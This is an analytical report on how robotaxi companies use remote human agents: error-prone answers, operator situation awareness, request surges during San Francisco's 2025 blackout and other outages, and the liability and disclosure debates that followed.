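Suppose that agents wrongly answer "No" for one active bus in 100 and correctly answer "No" for 99 inactive buses in 100. The software can combine the answer with its own estimate by using Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{No})}{P(\bar{A} \mid \text{No})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\bar{A})} \times \frac{P(\text{No} \mid A)}{P(\text{No} \mid \bar{A})}$$

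- $A$ means that the signals are active, and $\bar{A}$ that they are not.
- $P(A)$ is the car's own estimate before it gets the answer.
- The last fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99.

If the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, the odds are 9 to 1. One "No" reduces them to 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%.

| Car's own estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
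|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

An 8.3% chance of illegally passing a bus is too high. If one illegal pass is as bad as a thousand ordinary waits, driving on is as bad, on average, as 83 waits, so the car should stay where it is or ask someone else. In the last row, the car and the agent disagree and are equally reliable, so each is equally likely to be right.

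Software that replaces its own reading with the agent's answer would put the chance at zero in every row. Waymo's software may have done this, or it may have weighed the answer and still decided to go, because its own reading was weak or because it relied too heavily on agents' answers.

Waymo scores correctness and Tesla audits a random selection of help requests, so both companies must have some idea of how often agents are wrong. Neither has published an error rate.

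### How long people need to understand a scene

A remote agent usually joins a scene that is already under way. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) used expert interviews to break remote work into steps. Directly after being notified, the operator has to assess the situation before helping. One expert stressed that remote driving is profitable only if operators spend their waiting time on other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. An operator interrupted in another task has to switch attention before assessing the new scene.

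Researchers call this understanding situation awareness and often divide it into three levels. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies these levels to remote operators. The operator must first perceive the relevant things, such as signs and other road users, then work out what they mean in combination, and then predict what will happen next. Mistakes at one level carry over to the next. Video makes even the first level harder, and the paper cites a 2001 study in which people watching remote video did poorly at identifying objects and staying oriented.

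Measured times vary with what people have to understand. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collects several results:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Get the gist of a scene | milliseconds |
| Reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Become aware of a hidden or developing hazard | about 8 seconds |
| Feel safe enough to take over the driving in a simulator | about 12 seconds |
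| Judge the other cars' speeds relative to one's own | 20 seconds or more |

The 34 people in the three-lane experiment watched clips of 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a diagram. Lu, Happee and de Winter ran a similar experiment with 32 people and an eye tracker. They cite earlier research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

An average exchange with a Waymo agent takes only seconds. That may be enough, because the experiments mostly tested people preparing to drive, and an agent asked about a stop arm does not need to know the speed of every car nearby. But an agent deciding whether a car can safely pull out would need closer to the longer times in the experiments, and the 20 seconds needed to judge speeds is a good reason to leave that judgement to the ADS.

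A narrow question can also direct attention away from other evidence. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) deliberately avoided rigid questions. They showed ten people eight driving videos from four types of road. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Someone describing the whole scene in Austin would probably mention children waiting to board, but someone asked only about the signals might not.

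*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* reports a more encouraging result from a test of a prototype workstation in Germany. Its 34 participants had the professional background that German law requires of a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. Even while doing a second task, they understood the scenes well enough to resolve simulated requests quickly. But they knew they were in a study, and an agent in the middle of a night shift may be less attentive.

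Studies like this are also too small to measure rare mistakes. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested a command-based interface on 14 people, 12 of whom had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles remotely. If 14 people each answered ten questions and were wrong 1% of the time, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no mistakes. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of guiding cars through roadworks with 23 participants, who clearly preferred planning a path. That helps a developer choose an interface, but people can still give wrong answers through an interface they like, such as telling a car that the wrong lane is closed.

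### When the human and the car rely on each other

People tend to rely too much on automated systems and to discount information that contradicts them, which is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people in aviation and monitoring work to follow a system's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

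Automation bias may be smaller among trained remote staff than the best-known experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. We can't infer from this how remote agents behave, but it is a reason not to assume that they approve whatever a car proposes.

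In Austin, by contrast, the car deferred to the human. The car and the human can also rely on each other in the same exchange. An agent who believes that the car will reject any unsafe answer may check the video less carefully, while the car's software treats the answer as carefully checked, so neither really checks it. The companies' public assurances could make this worse if their staff believe them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Waymo teaches its agents about the capabilities of the ADS, and that training should tell them plainly which kinds of wrong answer the car will not catch.

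The display can also affect whether an operator intervenes. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell tested an interface that showed how likely each vehicle was to need help, with a timer for stationary vehicles and an alert ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. However, a car that has stopped for a school bus is probably still behaving correctly after ten seconds, and an alert might make the operator think it needs to move.

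### Requiring the car to agree before it lifts a protective rule

The most direct remedy for the Austin error is to let the car move after a "No" only if its own cameras also show the stop arms in and the lights off. "Yes, the signals are active" should be enough to keep it stopped. The extra check applies only to "No" because moving by mistake can put a child at risk, which is more serious than a delay.

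This rule would make some cars wait unnecessarily. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 school buses a week and wrongly detect active signals on one in 200. Fifteen times a week, a car would reject a correct "No" from the remote agent. Most of these cars would wait only until the bus drove off, which seems a minor delay. But a parked bus with its stop arm stuck out could hold a car indefinitely, so the developer would need a way to override the rule, such as approval from a supervisor. The supervisor would have to look at the bus again rather than just confirm the agent's answer.

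This remedy works less well at the unusual row of cones. The car asks for help there because it cannot tell which lane is closed, so it has no firm reading to compare with the person's answer. It would often stay stuck if it required agreement, but otherwise one person's answer would decide what it does.

### A second opinion or an "unsure" answer

A second agent can help when the car has little evidence of its own. Two agents who are each wrong once in 100 answers will disagree about 2% of the time. When they disagree, the car can stay stopped while someone investigates. But both agents see video from the same cameras, so if a passing van hides the stop arm, both may miss it. Showing the second agent a later part of the video, without the first agent's answer, would make a shared mistake less likely.

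If an answer takes five seconds, asking a second agent only after the first has replied increases the wait to ten. Asking both at once adds little delay but takes the same amount of extra staff time. A company could limit the extra work by seeking second opinions only when an answer would lift a protective rule. If that were one request in 20, agents would have 5% more answers to give. None of the companies' letters mentions requiring two people to agree, though Motional's agents can pass difficult requests to supervisors on site.

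An "unsure" button would be simpler to add, and an agent who cannot see the stop arm clearly would not have to choose between "Yes" and "No". For a school bus, "unsure" should keep the car stopped, as "Yes" does. The NTSB does not say what replies besides "Yes" and "No" were available in Austin.

Agents might press the "unsure" button too often. At Waymo, they would have good reason to avoid a definite answer because they could lose their certification. A target for handling time could instead make them press it too rarely, if "unsure" led to a longer session. The company would have to count how often each agent used the button and check a sample of those cases against the video, as it already does with ordinary answers.

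### Asking a better question

The Austin prompt contained two questions, so the agent's "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A log of the exchange would not show which the agent meant.

It would be clearer to ask "Is a stop arm out?" and "Are any red lights flashing?" An agent can answer these by looking at specific parts of the video, and the car can compare each answer with what its cameras detect. The software could also require the agent to mark the retracted stop arm on the image before answering "No". This would take a few more seconds, but an agent who couldn't find the arm would notice the problem before the car moved. Clearer wording won't help an agent who is looking at the wrong vehicle, so the software should also highlight the bus.

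A harder choice for developers is whether to show the agent the car's own interpretation of the scene. A label such as "stop arm detected, 90%" can expose a misunderstanding, but the agent may simply agree with it, making its answer less useful as a second opinion. A company could ask for the agent's answer first and show the car's interpretation only if the two conflict. The agent could then reconsider, which would take another few seconds.

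### Rechecking just before the car moves

Motional says its ADS evaluates its surroundings when it carries out a manoeuvre, and Waymo's continues to validate suggestions while it drives. These checks protect well against obstacles that appear after an agent has answered. They would protect against a wrong fact from the agent only if the car also rechecked whatever triggered the original rule.

In Austin, that means looking for the stop arms again before setting off, and continuing to look on the way to the bus. The check would add almost no delay. A car that pulls away at 1.5 m/s² takes about four and a half seconds to cover 15 metres, long enough for its software to process the camera images many times. It would then be doing about 15 mph and could stop within another 6 metres by braking at 4 m/s². The developer would have to make sure that the agent's "No" did not switch off the search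 for the stop arms, or the recheck would find only a clear lane.

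## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

Second opinions and slower, more careful answers depend on a remote agent being free, and usually one is. Waymo's 70 or so agents can support thousands of cars because few cars need help at any given moment and their problems are unrelated. For example, a badly parked lorry in Phoenix doesn't make a fallen cone in Atlanta more likely.

Suppose a fleet sends an average of 60 requests a minute, and an agent spends 30 seconds on each. About 30 agents will be busy at a typical moment. If the requests are independent, that number varies by roughly its square root, or five to six agents, so a team of 70 would almost never have everyone busy at once. Doubling the fleet doubles the average number of busy agents but increases the variation by only about 40%, so a large fleet needs proportionally fewer spare agents than a small one.

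The calculation fails when a single event, such as a power cut, gives hundreds of cars the same problem within minutes.

### A queue that grows by 60 requests a minute

Apart from the team of 70, the numbers in this example are assumptions. If each agent takes 30 seconds per request, the team answers 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A new request then waits 600 ÷ 140 minutes, or about four minutes and 17 seconds, before an agent looks at it. In general:

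$$W = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

- $W$ is the wait for a request that arrives after $t$ minutes.
- $\lambda$ is the number of requests arriving per minute.
- $\mu$ is the number the team can answer per minute, when that is less than $\lambda$.

| Change | Requests per minute | Requests the team can settle per minute | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
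| None | 200 | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| Ten more agents | 200 | 160 | 400 | 2.5 minutes |
| 35 more agents | 200 | 210 | almost none | a few seconds |
| Cars ask half as often | 100 | 140 | almost none | almost none |
| Each answer serves two cars | 200 | 280 | almost none | almost none |

Hiring more agents is the least attractive of these changes. The company would need 50% more agents, and the new ones would have little to do except during a few hours a year. If the fleet grew to five times its size and sent 1,000 requests a minute, the company would need 500 agents. Making cars request help less often, or applying one answer to every car at a junction, works at any fleet size.

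The delay also continues after the surge ends. If arrivals fell back to 60 a minute after the first ten minutes, the original team would need another seven and a half minutes to clear the backlog.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car waiting at one junction doesn't reach the next and ask again. Suppose 829 cars, the number Waymo had in the affected part of San Francisco during the power cut, each ask for help once every four minutes or so of driving. They send about 200 requests a minute at first, but the rate drops as cars stop. Eventually, about 250 cars are stopped at any time, each for nearly two minutes. That is still enough to jam a city centre, and the model leaves out cars that receive an answer but can't move because another car is in the way.

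### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company's post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some cars also waited for a remote agent's confirmation.

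Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own buildings had also lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents answered late, and some cars stood at dark junctions in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

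Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that some had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, staff or responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because it counted stops as cars.

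The stuck robotaxis disrupted public transport and emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stuck Waymos blocked public transport, and one delay lasted 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters heading for the burning substation had to move another Waymo. The agency thinks its public transport figures are far too low because staff were busy running the service. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, so ending the rides did not quickly clear the streets.

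During the power cut, emergency dispatchers also had to wait on their direct line to Waymo. They called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was texting Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

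### A sound rule and a cautious exception

The general rule for dark signals worked thousands of times that day. The special case, asking for confirmation, was also reasonable for a single car, because it usually takes only a few seconds and provides a second opinion. But the combination of the two stopped traffic when many cars asked at once.

The earlier calculation of when a car should ask for help used a fixed penalty for waiting. In a blackout, each request makes every later one wait longer, so a threshold that works for one car doesn't work for 829 cars. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to its current scale.

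Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software determined when the cars requested help, and someone responsible for the cars needed to know how many agents would be free.

Patchy mobile coverage may also have slowed some answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. But Waymo still received a surge of requests, so many cars must have had a connection. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the number of agents on duty, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had too few agents or handled the queue badly.

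### What Waymo changed afterwards

Both of California's robotaxi regulators looked into the event. At a 9 January conference, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo gave the number of stops.

By then the company had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there would ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March, it said it had also given hotline staff more training and created a triage system for operational problems. It declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity.

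Waymo has not explained how its software uses the blackout mark, but Bayes' rule shows why one could help. Suppose a car's camera images are 1,000 times as likely if a signal is dead as if it is working but hidden or hard to see. On an ordinary day, when perhaps one signal in 1,000 is dead, the odds that this one is dead are about even, so the car should ask for help. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are dead, the same images make the odds 9,000 to 1, so the car has little reason to ask. By marking the region, one person could therefore prevent hundreds of requests.

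The mark has to disappear when the power returns, or a car that fails to detect a working red light will be too likely to treat the signal as dead. The mark also indicates only whether a signal is dead. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions on 20 December, and the four-way-stop rule was wrong there whether or not the signal was dead.

### Fireworks and floods

San Francisco's next big disruption came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for fireworks and Waymos stalled in the gridlock. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same traffic. So were the tow trucks sent for the disabled cars, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The city had planned for the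 event, and a geofence (a digital boundary meant to control where the cars went) was in place. Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served some of the city's largest events, including World Cup matches.

A fix for blackouts could not have prevented this, because a remote worker's answer cannot recharge a battery or clear a crowd from the road. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), citing a local blog, reports that several Waymos stalled in traffic in November where water covered two lanes of Oak Street. Several stalled cars can block a street even when there are too few of them to overload a remote team.

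After the July gridlock, Lurie asked the state to make companies show through testing that their cars can cope with surges in traffic and demand. "Prove it before you deploy it", he wrote, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). After the blackout, Koopman had similarly said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. SFMTA wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with public agencies, and wants the requirements to grow with the fleet. Tying requirements to fleet size matters most, since the confirmation check had worked until the fleet became too large for it.

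### Wuhan, where more than 100 cars stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police called it a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that a few passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

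The most likely explanation is a lost connection, though the evidence is thin. A customer-service worker told the same passenger that there was a network fault. A commentary in 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also blames a break between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which it says triggered a rule to stop on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this. It had not published the cause or described its repairs when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service had partly resumed, mostly in outlying districts.

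If the connection did fail, extra remote agents couldn't have helped, and field crews would have had to clear the cars. Missy Cummings estimates that a typical Waymo hold-up takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. At that rate, ten crews would need three hours and 20 minutes to clear 100 cars, even if the stopped cars didn't block their way.

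Stopping when the connection fails is tolerable for one car on a quiet street, but it is a bad rule for a whole fleet that shares a network, because one outage could stop many cars at once. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the ADS to choose a reasonable response on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. For a car on the ring road, that could mean driving to the next exit before parking.

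### Clearing blocked cars as a group

San Francisco's jams also arose because some robotaxis were blocking others, which a simple queue model leaves out. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that clearing the cars as a group may be difficult if the company's software treats each one as independent. Before Waymo published its account, he suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause spiralling delays, worse than those from a shortage of agents alone.

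GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf during the blackout. Suppose six cars stand nose to tail and only the front one has room to move. In the worst case, the cars ask for help in order from back to front, and agents answer in that order. The first five answers achieve nothing because those cars are boxed in. The sixth frees the front car, and the remaining five have to ask again. Clearing the line this way takes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 answers. An agent who could see the whole line and start at the front would need six. At 30 seconds per answer, that is three minutes of work instead of ten and a half.

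To do this, the company would have to group requests by location and give each group to one agent. The software could then prioritize the group blocking an ambulance route and, within that group, the car blocking the most others. One answer, such as "the signal is dead", could work for all six cars.

Sharing one answer among several cars also spreads any mistake in it. A wrong "No" sent one Waymo past a school bus in Austin, and the same answer could have sent six cars past if they had shared it. Each car should therefore still check the answer against its own cameras, and the agent should probably release one car and watch it go before releasing the others.

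### The Austin shooting of March 2026

Even a short wait for help can be dangerous. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, police and paramedics were responding to a mass shooting in central Austin when a Waymo picking up a passenger tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the incident from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and used his phone to scan a code on the car that connected him to Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he got into the driver's seat. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive into a car park. The episode lasted under three minutes, according to Waymo.

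The ambulance took another route. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told Axios that the delay did not significantly affect patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

Minutes after the scene in the video, firefighters found four or five Waymos stacked up at another junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. A fire battalion chief quoted in the Austin Chronicle said crews tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. An Austin police lieutenant said that officers had noticed since July 2023 that robotaxis struggled to follow people directing traffic, and that the cars obeyed traffic signals more reliably than they obeyed officers.

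Waymo could have kept the cars away by blocking off a zone around the emergency. The city expects companies to use a radius of about 1,000 feet for a major emergency, but an ambulance commander said Waymo's zone was much smaller. Council member Paige Ellis told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that about half an hour passed between the dispatchers' message and the zone taking effect. Waymo said it set up its first zones as soon as it learned of the incident and enlarged them as the city clarified its scale. Both accounts could be true if the first message was vague or the first zone was too small.

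A faster answer from a remote human would have helped the cars at the second junction, but a boundary would have been better, because cars outside it would not have needed to request help.

### Acting alone, leaving early or letting responders drive

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the December jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to go without the extra confirmation. He may well be right about dark signals, but Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to wait, which would settle the question. If agents said "go" 999 times in 1,000, the check added a lot of delay for very little protection. Letting cars act alone is much harder to justify at an emergency scene. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

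Withdrawing cars early prevents the queue from forming. On 20 December, Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. Its new alert responds to requests, so on the same timetable it would have gone off at around 5 p.m. and saved less than an hour. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have gone off in the early afternoon. But withdrawn cars still have to cross dark junctions, and a video showed cars jammed outside a depot that evening. Parking at the nearest safe kerb would often be better than driving back to the depot. Either way, the company would lose rides, and passengers would have to do without them while other transport was failing.

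Letting responders move the cars takes the least preparation by the company and the most work by the city. According to SFMTA, firefighters usually try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, they can release control to a firefighter, who drives it away. At the Austin officer's pace, moving all 63 cars that needed retrieval in December would have taken about three hours of responders' time. That day, San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than average. Waymo and the city agree that they already rely too much on responders to move cars. Austin has little choice, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating robotaxis since 2017 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a proposed federal standard that would, in theory,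 keep the cars from blocking responders.

Responders' access can also depend on reaching the company. The officer in Austin needed someone at Waymo to answer, and in San Francisco's blackout, that person might have been as hard to reach as the agents the cars were waiting for. A company could give trained crews a way to release a car without calling, such as a code that its emergency staff can change. The company would have to guard against theft, and the car would have to confirm that it had stopped before giving up control. A firefighter could then move the car even if the hotline was busy or the network was down.

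## Who is responsible for remote help, and what must be disclosed?

A firefighter who gets into a stalled robotaxi and moves it is plainly driving it. People disagree about whether a remote agent whose answer sends a car through a junction is also driving. The companies say that the automated driving system (ADS) is the only driver, except in the rare cases when Tesla's staff take control. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that anyone whose input can cause a crash is in some sense a driver. The dispute affects whom an injured person can sue, what licence a remote worker should hold, and how much the companies should have to publish about remote help.

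### An accelerator pedal is also an input

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described what its remote agents send to a car as "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. A modern car's computer combines the pedal's position with many other signals before it powers the wheels, but the person pressing the pedal is still driving.

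He also challenged Waymo to say in writing that its agents are not drivers. Within two weeks, Waymo's letter to Markey said that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, objects to the word "directly". He imagines a streetcar on a fixed route whose only driving task is to obey traffic lights, and changes it a little at a time:

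1. An operator on board works the pedals.
2. The company moves the operator to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons.
3. Software makes most of the decisions, while the operator watches and corrects it.
4. The operator connects only when the software asks whether a light is red or green.
5. Engineers feed the answer into a learned model, which almost always moves the streetcar after "go".
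6. The company renames the operator an "assistant" and says that the software makes all the driving decisions.

An operator who wrongly chooses "go" at a red light can cause the same crash at every stage. The last stage changes the operator's job title but not the technology, so Koopman concludes that the operator is still responsible.

He is right about the job title, but the earlier changes matter more than he allows. Once the operator connects only on request, nobody remote is watching for hazards that the software has missed. His example also depends on "go" nearly always moving the streetcar, whereas Waymo says its cars can refuse an answer. Waymo has not published how often they refuse. The agents would be giving advice if the cars refused one answer in five, but would in effect be deciding if the cars refused only one in 10,000.

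At least twice, a remote worker's wrong answer has led a Waymo to go where it should not have. Besides the school bus incident in Austin, Koopman cites a Forbes report of a car that ran a red light in January 2024 after a remote worker's mistake. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control and fell. The car did not hit the rider, and there were no reports of injuries.

### Whether a waiting car is still at Level 4

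Koopman suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then return to Level 4. SAE International's standard allows a vehicle to change levels during a trip, but its definitions don't fit this case well. A Level 2 supervisor has to notice what the software misses, whereas a Waymo agent only answers a question while the car continues to monitor the road.

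The standard's example of the empty bag also counts against his view. Recognising an object is part of watching the road, yet SAE International classes the person who recognises the bag as an assistant. The British definition of remote driving depends on whether someone monitors the road in order to intervene, which Waymo says its agents do not do.

Koopman argues more convincingly that these definitions cannot settle who is to blame. He points out that the SAE standard does not cover safety, and that the engineers who wrote it did not have the legal duty of care in mind. The legal meaning of "driver" also varies between states. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman sets the SAE levels aside and sorts people by their jobs. The table applies his six roles to robotaxi staff.

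| Role | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tesla employee steering a stuck car | Control the car with care |
| Supervisor | Safety monitor watching the road | Notice trouble without a request |
| Decider | Waymo agent answering a question about a school bus | Take reasonable care over that answer |
| Responder | Member of Waymo's Event Response Team after a collision | Work out what happened and act in time |
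| Standby | Agent waiting for the next request | Stay alert enough to help |
| Maintainer | Technician at a depot | Find and repair faults correctly |

This is more useful than arguing over whether someone is a "driver" or an "assistant", because a person who makes a decision can owe a duty of care for that one answer without being responsible for the whole trip. Koopman adds that employers should not blame staff for mistakes that the job makes inevitable. An agent who has only a few seconds to answer an ambiguous question would have a good defence.

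### What an injured person would have to prove

Suppose the car in Austin had hit a child. In a negligence claim, the family would argue that a reasonably careful agent, looking at the same video, would have seen the stop arms. If the agent was an employee doing their job, the employer would normally have to pay. In a product liability claim, the family would have to show that the car or its software was defective, which could mean hiring experts to examine how the software weighs an agent's answer.

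Koopman believes that companies call their agents assistants partly to keep claims under product liability, where they are more expensive for victims and harder to win. His statement that companies are currently immune from negligence claims over their technology seems too strong, and he acknowledges that he is not a lawyer. A road worker who waves a motorist into oncoming traffic can be negligent without driving, and a court could treat a remote assistant the same way. A victim could also accuse the company of training its agents badly. But without a clear law, victims would have to argue these points case by case.

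A statute can remove some of the doubt about responsibility by naming a remote driver as the vehicle's operator. Courts can then apply the familiar rules for drivers and their employers, as a commentator named Gallun explains in an interview with Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. Claims against the manufacturer remain available. Other laws leave a gap. According to Koopman, Oklahoma's law makes the computer responsible, but a computer is not a legal person and cannot pay damages.

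Koopman would let the victim collect compensation first and have the manufacturer and the operating company divide the cost afterward. Germany and Britain already have similar rules. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate the victim of a crash the car causes, and lets the insurer recover the cost from whoever was at fault.

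### Foreign staff and driving licences

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. Those in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, pass an upper-intermediate English test and learn American road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this inadequate, because road rules differ between countries and a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American rules.

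An American driving licence is also weak evidence that a remote agent is qualified to help. The test mostly covers handling a car, which agents never do, and an agent in Michigan, like the one who answered about the Austin school bus, may never have studied Texas law. Motional makes an exception for a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and they may still be able to tell whether a bus's stop arm is out.

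A driving licence lets an employer check someone's driving record, which is why Aurora requires one. An exam on the questions remote agents will answer, under the law of each state where the cars drive, would test their knowledge of the rules better than a licence does. Waymo could add state law to its existing certification tests.

After a crash, a family in Texas would struggle to bring a remote worker in the Philippines before an American court. Waymo oversees its foreign agents through outside vendors, so it might also argue that it did not employ the person who made the mistake. Koopman doubts that blaming "semi-disposable remote assistants" would make roads safer. A law could instead make the company liable for every remote answer its cars use, regardless of who gave it or where. Markey's office also worries that foreign law could weaken American data protection, which this rule would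 not address.

### Seven companies and fourteen questions

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff helped the cars, where they worked, what licences they held, how long the signals took and how the companies protected the connection from attack. All seven replied by 26 March, and none disclosed how often staff intervened.

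The companies give different reasons in their letters. Waymo says the rate would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla leaves the question out of its answers and refers to trade secrets at the end of its letter. Nuro warns that disclosing specific operational details could create security weaknesses. Aurora writes only that the frequency varies, and offers a private briefing. May Mobility, which also complains about comparability, says its technology changes too quickly for past rates to predict future ones.

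The security argument makes sense for network designs and internal procedures, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of requests per 1,000 miles. A competitor could learn a little about how well a service is doing, but not how to copy it. Waymo has also shown that it can release sensitive figures. It gave California's utilities regulator the number of stops during San Francisco's blackout, while saying that it still claimed confidentiality for similar data in its quarterly reports.

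The best argument for caution comes from Koopman, a critic of the industry, who warns that counting help requests can make cars less safe if it pressures a company to reduce them. Markey (2026) doesn't treat every request as a failure either. In a letter of 31 March asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, he wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He argued that the industry's promise of fewer road deaths depends on an honest account of how the cars operate.

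### How often Cruise's cars asked for help

Cruise eventually disclosed how often its cars used remote help. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and spent 2% to 4% of their driving time in one.

Cruise's two figures, one remote help session every four to five miles and 2% to 4% of time spent in sessions, are consistent with each other. At an average of 10 mph, a car covers that distance in 24 to 30 minutes, so each session would last between half a minute and just over a minute. The figures also fit Cruise's reported ratio of one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, since an agent who was busy all the time could have served 25 to 50. But Cruise said that its cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it, so the rate of requests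 does not show how often they would have been stuck without it.

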